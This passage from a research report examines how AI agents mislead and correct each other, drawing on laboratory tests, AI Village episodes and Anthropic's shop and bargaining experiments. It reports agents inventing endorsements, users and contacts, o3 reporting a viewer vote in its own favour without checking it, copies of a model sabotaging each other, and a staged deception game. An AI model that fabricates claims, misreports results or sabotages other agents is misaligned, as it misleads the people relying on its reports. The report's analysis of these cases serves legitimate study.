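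The judges responded to more than style. GPT-4o won more often against a copy of itself when it had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, by 56% to 68% depending on the judge. The summary made less difference for GPT-5.1. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1's highest overall. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges did, and the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Because they disagreed so often, it is hard to say that the models judged the arguments wrongly.

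### Spotting a liar and listening to a lone colleague

An agent at work may hear from several colleagues, one of whom is unreliable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes laboratory tests of this situation with Claude models. In one test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. When the scout lied at higher rates, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5.

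In a second test, four agents together had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%, which is worse than guessing.

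Telling an agent to be more sceptical might help in the first test and hurt in the second, much as Hussain and Nielbo found with scripted peers. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a better model can improve at both doubting a liar and accepting a lone correct fact.

Agents can also form false beliefs about each other without any persuader. In a test that Anthropic based on behaviour seen in a real deployment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In the runs that ended well, the agents shared their instructions and discovered that nobody had been hostile. That happened in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

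### Cases from deployed agents

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from the AI Village, a project in which frontier models pursue real goals with their own computers, internet access and a group chat. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

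Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, traces one false claim that spread among AI agents. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. One charity, Heifer International, turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined the tool but also "validated" it. The other Claude agents repeated the claim in dozens of emails and added to it, until one email said the charity had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the tool was "Heifer International validated" even though it had received its own rejection from the charity and recorded it in its notes.

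The agents' next project suggests that belief corruption explains only part of this behaviour. When they promoted a puzzle game to journalists, no agent had started a false rumour, but within five to ten emails most of them were inventing users and endorsements. Sonnet 4.5's claim probably determined which falsehood the agents told about the charity, but they might have exaggerated without it.

Agents in the Village have also corrected each other. When viewers voted on whether OpenAI's o3 should keep leading a project, o3 reported a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked them up and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. As in the laboratory, the correction came from an agent that could look at the evidence.

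On another occasion, according to the AI Village team, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, every agent came to believe it was real, and they wasted more than eight hours as a result. Carrigan quotes this statement in *Why we need a machine sociology #4*. It gives the team's conclusion without the messages behind it, so it is weaker evidence than the Heifer case, where readers can compare the emails with the agents' notes.

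A correction can itself be wrong. In an episode from *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly remembered replying to a comment online. Another agent reported that it couldn't find the comment. Opus checked, as a careful agent should, but its tool gave it a misleading view of the web page. Opus misread the page and concluded that it had imagined the reply.

The organisers also staged a test of deception, described in Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, in which 12 agents built a computer game together while randomly chosen saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. The others caught four saboteurs, and two succeeded on their second attempt. On one day, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see the word "egg" in the blank spaces of a script by GPT-5. The agents voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur, and GPT-5 apologised. Because the rules encouraged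 suspicion, this is weak evidence of how often agents would make false accusations in ordinary work.

### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small office shop. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving too much away. The manager, which ran on the same underlying model, approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

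The manager was no better at catching a legal problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic suggests that the two agents shared blind spots because they were the same model. This fits the evidence that copies of a model make the same mistakes, but the shop never had a manager running on a different model, so the explanation wasn't tested there.

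Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom and staged what an account in To Vima calls a "boardroom coup". They gave Claudius a forged document in which the company's board suspended the manager's powers. Claudius passed the message on to the manager, which accepted it after some discussion. One agent misled another, though people had written the falsehood.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained with each other over the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People rated both models' deals as equally fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

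This is better evidence than a single anecdote, because the models were assigned at random. But the employees exchanged real goods only in a market where every agent was Opus, so the comparison comes from simulated deals. It also measures bargaining, and a seller can hold out for a higher price without making the buyer believe anything false.

### How much the cases can show

There is little evidence on how often deployed agents mislead each other. The Village and shop accounts describe memorable incidents chosen by the people who ran the projects or wrote about them. Cases where an agent read a false claim and ignored it are less likely to be reported. Without a count of the false claims that agents received and rejected, nobody can calculate a persuasion rate from these accounts or compare it with the laboratory figures.

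Social networks for agents could supply many more exchanges, but readers may not be able to tell whether a person wrote a post and published it through an agent's account, or told the agent what to argue. A post is good evidence of one agent persuading another only if a log shows that a model wrote it, what instructions its owner had given, and what the other agent had read before it changed its answer.
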